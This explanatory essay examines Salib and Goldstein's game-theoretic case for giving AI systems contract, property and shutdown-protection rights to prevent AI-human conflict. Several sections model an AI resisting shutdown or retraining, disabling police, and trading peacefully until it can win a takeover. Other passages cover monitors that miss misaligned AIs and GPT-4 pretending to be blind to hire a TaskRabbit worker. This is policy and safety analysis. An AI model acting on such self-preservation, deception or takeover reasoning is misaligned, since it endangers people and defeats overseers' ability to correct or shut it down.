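Suppose a company owns an AI whose goals only partly match the company's. The company would get more from a replacement whose goals matched better, so it wants to shut the AI down or retrain it. Either would stop the AI from pursuing its goals, so the AI has a reason to resist. The police and perhaps the army would then side with the company, which gives the AI a reason to disable them too. Salib and Goldstein therefore treat an attack by either side as an attempt to end the other's power permanently.

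They use these invented payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

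The game would change if, for example, attacking a peaceful opponent brought only 2,500. Each side would then leave the other alone as long as it trusted the other to do the same. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) has a similar condition in its model, where peace is possible only if the AI expects to get less from a confrontation than from avoiding one. In the same model, an AI that fears an imminent human attack has more reason to confront.

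Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't deter it from fighting, because it already expects its owner to shut it down. A contract not to fight wouldn't help either, because if the AI seized power, no court would be left to enforce the contract.

### A right not to be shut down

Many countries protect some animals from needless cruelty. The law could similarly forbid companies to delete an AI or change its goals without its consent. The company could still make the AI work for it all day. Salib and Goldstein model this as follows:

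| | Humans exploit the AI | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI obeys | AI 1,500, humans 3,500 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

An exploited AI now gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by fighting, so it obeys. But humans are safe only as long as they exploit it. If they became kinder and left it alone, it would get more by attacking them than by continuing to obey.

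This peace also depends on the exact payoffs. In the first table, humans who attack a peaceful AI get 5,000 and the AI gets nothing. The new right moves 1,500 of that to the AI. To keep the peace, the AI must get more than 1,000 or it will fight, and humans must keep more than 3,000 or they will stop exploiting it. Both are possible only if the total is above 4,000, so no transfer would work if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000.

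The AI would also have good reason to doubt the promise. Every protection requires humans to give something up, so they would be tempted to withdraw it, especially if they expected the AI to become more dangerous. The Sioux and Māori faced the same commitment problem, except that here humans are the side making the promise. Salib and Goldstein point to factory farming as evidence that people can't be relied on to grant rights out of kindness when doing so requires a large sacrifice.

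### How small exchanges could add up

Contracts, by contrast, can leave both sides better off. Suppose a seller has something worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, and they agree on a price of 3. Each ends up with 3, instead of the 1 each would have without the exchange. But if one side performs first, the other can cheat. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a court changes the payoffs by making the cheat pay compensation.

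| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays and seller delivers | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only the seller performs | Buyer 5, seller 0 | 2 each |
| Only the buyer performs | Buyer 0, seller 5 | 2 each |
| Neither performs | 1 each | 1 each |

Without a contract, no exchange takes place, because each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. A contract changes this by making it better for each side to keep its word.

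An AI that could make contracts might sell people a new vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. It would need property rights to keep the computing time. It would also need the right to sue anyone who damaged its computers, because an offer from someone who was legally free to destroy them would be more like a threat.

In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side earns 3 from an exchange, while a successful attack earns the attacker 5,000. But an attack ends the relationship, whereas the two sides can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned 5,001, which is more than it would have gained by winning a war.

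They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is weak evidence about AI, because neither study concerned a party that could easily replace the people it traded with.

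In the AXRP podcast episode *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib gives the host, Daniel Filan, an example with a bigger gap in power. The United States could easily seize Guatemala's natural resources, but it buys Guatemalan coffee instead, because even an easy war costs something. But the United States did take the Black Hills from the Sioux once the gold there was worth more to it than peace.

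### How long trade has to last

An economy could complete 1,667 exchanges in a moment, so the number doesn't correspond to any particular length of time. Each side must expect future trade to be worth more than everything it could gain by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write in a footnote that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. But there may be no number that is large enough. With a discount factor of δ from one exchange to the next, endless trade is worth

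3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

This is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If the sides trade once a day, that condition is fairly easy to meet, since a side could value next year's trade at only about 80% of this year's and still meet it. If they trade once a year, they have to be extraordinarily patient.

A risk that trade will end has the same effect. Even a perfectly patient AI would attack if it thought each exchange had more than a 0.06% chance of being the last. At 0.06%, it would expect about 1,667 exchanges.

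The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. An AI that had traded peacefully for years would therefore lose its past earnings by attacking. That seems unrealistic, because the AI would already have used its computing time and would keep the results. If so, past trade doesn't deter an attack, and peace lasts only as long as the AI expects enough future trade to make attacking not worthwhile.

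A more serious problem is that in the model victory brings a single payment, while trade brings an income. In reality, a victorious AI could keep using the land and computers it had taken. If they earned it 4 for every 3 it would have earned by trading, the total gains from trade would never exceed those from victory, however long trade lasted. Thompson's model has the same weakness when the land is worth more to the AI than the tax.

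Even if trade is worth more than victory, each side has to trust the other to trade. A side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing, so it's still rational to attack someone who is about to attack you. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If peaceful trade is worth X in total and the AI thinks humans will trade with probability p, it should trade if

p × X > p × 5,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000

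| Exchanges expected | Value to each side | Trust needed for trading to be the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 4% |

So 1,667 exchanges are enough only if each side is almost certain that the other will trade, but the trust needed falls quickly as trade becomes more valuable. Salib and Goldstein think granting AI systems rights would build this trust by showing that humans intend to trade.

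*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) also uses an assurance game and finds that present AI development doesn't meet the conditions for cooperation. Developers can't see clearly what their AIs want, and the AIs have no reason to believe that humans are looking after their welfare and no recourse against humans who break their word. A right to sue would help with the last problem, at least while the courts were fair to AIs.

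### What humans would sell

Humans could sell their existing property, such as computers, to AIs, but they could sell each item only once. So the proposal can keep the peace in the long run only if AIs continue to want human work.

Salib and Goldstein think people may stay better than AI at some jobs for longer than many expect. Human hands and brains evolved to deal with a messy physical world, and robots have had trouble even folding laundry. An AI that learned from human writing might also prefer to have humans do certain things. But Salib and Goldstein expect AI to become better than people at every job eventually.

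After that they rely on comparative advantage, following Noah Smith. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the taxes herself would cost $500 in lost fees.

An AI can copy itself, so it wouldn't run short of time as Alice does, but it might run short of chips. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. There are infinitely many, so it always has a use for another chip. It might therefore have people look after its servers instead of using chips to control a robot. In exchange, it could give them the formula for a vaccine, which it could produce easily and they would value highly. In this story, the better the AI gets at finding primes, the more it gains by leaving other work to humans.

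Salib and Goldstein, like Smith, accept that the argument fails if the AI is short of energy. It would then do best to take the power supply and let humans starve. They hope that a powerful AI would end the shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors. But it could take over existing power stations before the reactors were built, so this isn't very reassuring.

In the AXRP interview, Filan doubted that an AI would find it worthwhile to explain even a job like sweeping the server room to people. He added that wages could fall too low for people to survive. Salib agreed that either could happen, and claimed only that nobody knows when trade would stop being worthwhile.

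Guive Assadi also wants AIs to have property rights, but in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) he distinguishes his proposal from Salib and Goldstein's. He says they expect AIs to keep wanting to hire humans, for example to maintain data centres.

### Copies, wealth and the last exchange

Critics have objected that an AI could create a cheap specialist for every task, whereas Alice can't make another Betty. New workers would then be manufactured, and people couldn't keep even a comparative advantage for long. One co-author replied that every copy needs a chip, and that the AI might always have a better use for that chip than running the copy.

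Copying alone doesn't defeat the argument, since the chips AIs run on could still be scarce. But if AIs could make chips quickly, energy and land would become scarce instead, and humans need those too.

The critics also expect AIs with property rights to end up owning nearly everything. The authors accept that this could happen but think humans might still be very well off. They compare humans to South Korea, which became rich through trade, though the United States is richer still. However, South Korea has its own army. Humans who owned 1% of the world might have to ask the owners of the other 99% to protect their share.

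If AIs became wealthy, humans would also be tempted to pass a law confiscating their property. Supporters of the proposal answer that people would lose too much future trade. But trade also increases the amount an attacker could seize. After 10,000 exchanges, each side has earned 30,000. If half of the other side's earnings would survive a war, an attacker could gain 15,000 on top of the original 5,000. For peace to be worth as much, the attacker would have to expect at least 6,667 more exchanges, unless each exchange had also become more valuable.

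The most damaging objection is that trade wouldn't keep the peace if both sides knew when it would end. Suppose both know that robots will make human work worthless after the 5,000th exchange. At that exchange, each would rather win 5,000 than earn 3, so both attack and get 1,000. Knowing this, each would attack one exchange earlier, because 5,000 is more than 3 + 1,000. The same reasoning applies to every earlier exchange, so both attack at the first one.

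An example in the appendix to Salib and Goldstein seems to avoid this, but only because an attacker forfeits what it has already earned. Three exchanges bring each side 12 and a successful attack brings 10, so peace lasts to the end. If an attacker could keep the 8 from the first two exchanges, it would attack at the third and finish with 18.

Salib told AXRP that he is "medium worried" about this kind of problem. He accepts that a predictable end to trade in the near future would probably cause a war now, though an end two million years away wouldn't matter. Filan joked that perhaps nobody should find out how long human work will stay valuable, or at least tell the AIs. Salib agreed that peace depends on both sides thinking that trade could go on indefinitely. However, a capable AI would probably work out how long human work will stay valuable sooner than humans would.

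His better reply is that humans could use the peaceful years to put off the end. For example, they could grant rights to the first AGI only if it obeyed rules that slowed AI progress. In return, it might ask them to stop building stronger AIs that would compete with it. This deal might suit both sides, but each would have to check that the other was keeping its promise.

### Power, duties and timing

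Salib and Goldstein don't claim that rights would restrain an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself. They write that "we are dead either way" if the first AI that humans consider for rights is already that strong.

Rights could also help a weaker AI reach that point. It could trade peacefully while it bought chips or weapons, and attack once it was sure to win. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights would still make war less likely, because without them war is practically certain. That follows from their first table, but the table may be wrong. If the chance of war without rights were only 20%, letting the AI get rich could easily raise that chance.

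The proposal would therefore attach duties to the rights. AIs couldn't buy weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight, and they might have to report how they used their computing power. They also wouldn't have a right to privacy or to copy themselves freely. An AI with money could pay a fine for breaking a rule, whereas today a company can punish an AI only by retraining it or switching it off. The fine would depend on how much the offence helped the AI escape human control, even if nobody had been hurt yet.

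Humans might need other AIs to detect the offences. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models what happens if some of these monitors are misaligned. An AI that cares about humans gives them resources that a misaligned one keeps for itself, so misaligned AIs have an advantage unless monitors catch them. As they spread, fewer monitors are reliable. Misaligned AIs die out if their share of the population is below a tipping point and take over if it is above.

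Salib and Goldstein also suggest ways to ensure that an AI would still risk heavy losses by attacking humans. An off-switch that worked only some of the time could still deter an AI. So could a system that would wreck the production of advanced chips if an AI seized power. Losing those chips would hurt the AI much more than humans, who can do most of their computing on ordinary chips. But the system would no longer be a useful deterrent once the AI could quickly rebuild the chip factories.

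An off-switch seems to conflict with the proposal. Salib told AXRP that the rights would have to include some protection against being turned off, because an AI can't bargain freely with someone who may delete it for refusing. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the two are compatible because the law could weigh an AI's rights against human safety and allow a shutdown through a fair procedure. The paper argues that this would be at least as safe as treating the AI as a mere object.

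*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, proposing an inalienable right for AIs to own their weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) and the computing power they need to exist. It predicts that AIs would stay loyal to this arrangement partly because it would protect them from one another, which is close to Hanson's hope for a shared law.

Salib and Goldstein would rather grant AI systems rights too early than too late. Humans who trade with an AI they could still dominate are giving something up, so the AI has more reason to believe their offer is sincere. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* also finds that a binding commitment is most likely to work if humans make it while they still have leverage, because a later AI might outwit whoever enforces it.

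The danger is that people might find it hard to take the rights back. Salib and Goldstein think this wouldn't be a problem, because an attempted takeover would unite people against sharing the world with AIs. But an AI could also foresee that reaction. If all AIs could lose their property because of one AI's crime, they would have less reason to trust the law.

The companies would also have to agree to build AIs that could refuse to work for them. Filan suggested that the proposal might in effect stop AI development, because nobody would pay to create such a system. Salib replied that an AI could owe its makers perhaps 15 or 20% of its revenue until they had earned a fixed return. He conceded that this would make every exchange a little less valuable, which could lead an AI that was nearly indifferent between trade and war to choose war.

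### Deals between AI systems and people today

AI systems already bargain with people, but on somebody else's behalf. During early safety tests, GPT-4 had to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle of the kind websites use to block bots. When the worker asked why it needed help, GPT-4 pretended to be blind. A mattress company has made customers negotiate with its AI to get a discount. More recently, a customer talked a shop's chatbot into taking 80% off an £8,000 order.

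Salib and Goldstein cite the chatbot as an example of the foolish bargains that AIs sometimes make. They compare today's systems to children, who can legally cancel their contracts in most American states. They would wait to grant AIs rights until the systems could reliably use them to their own benefit.

Legally, the buyer or seller in these deals is the person or company using the AI. If an AI agent arranged for a courier to collect a parcel and the courier wasn't paid, the courier would have to pursue whoever was using the agent. If the courier took the money and never turned up, the agent couldn't sue.

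Salib told AXRP that banks probably wouldn't be allowed to open accounts for AIs, though an AI could perhaps hold cryptocurrency. Some trade might then develop without legal rights, since people and AIs that dealt with each other often would want to protect their reputations. He thinks this works mainly for small deals in close-knit groups, and that strangers need courts before they will risk large sums. An AI's owner could also take its savings. If OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, emptied GPT-6's wallet, GPT-6 would have no legal claim to the coins because it had never legally owned them.
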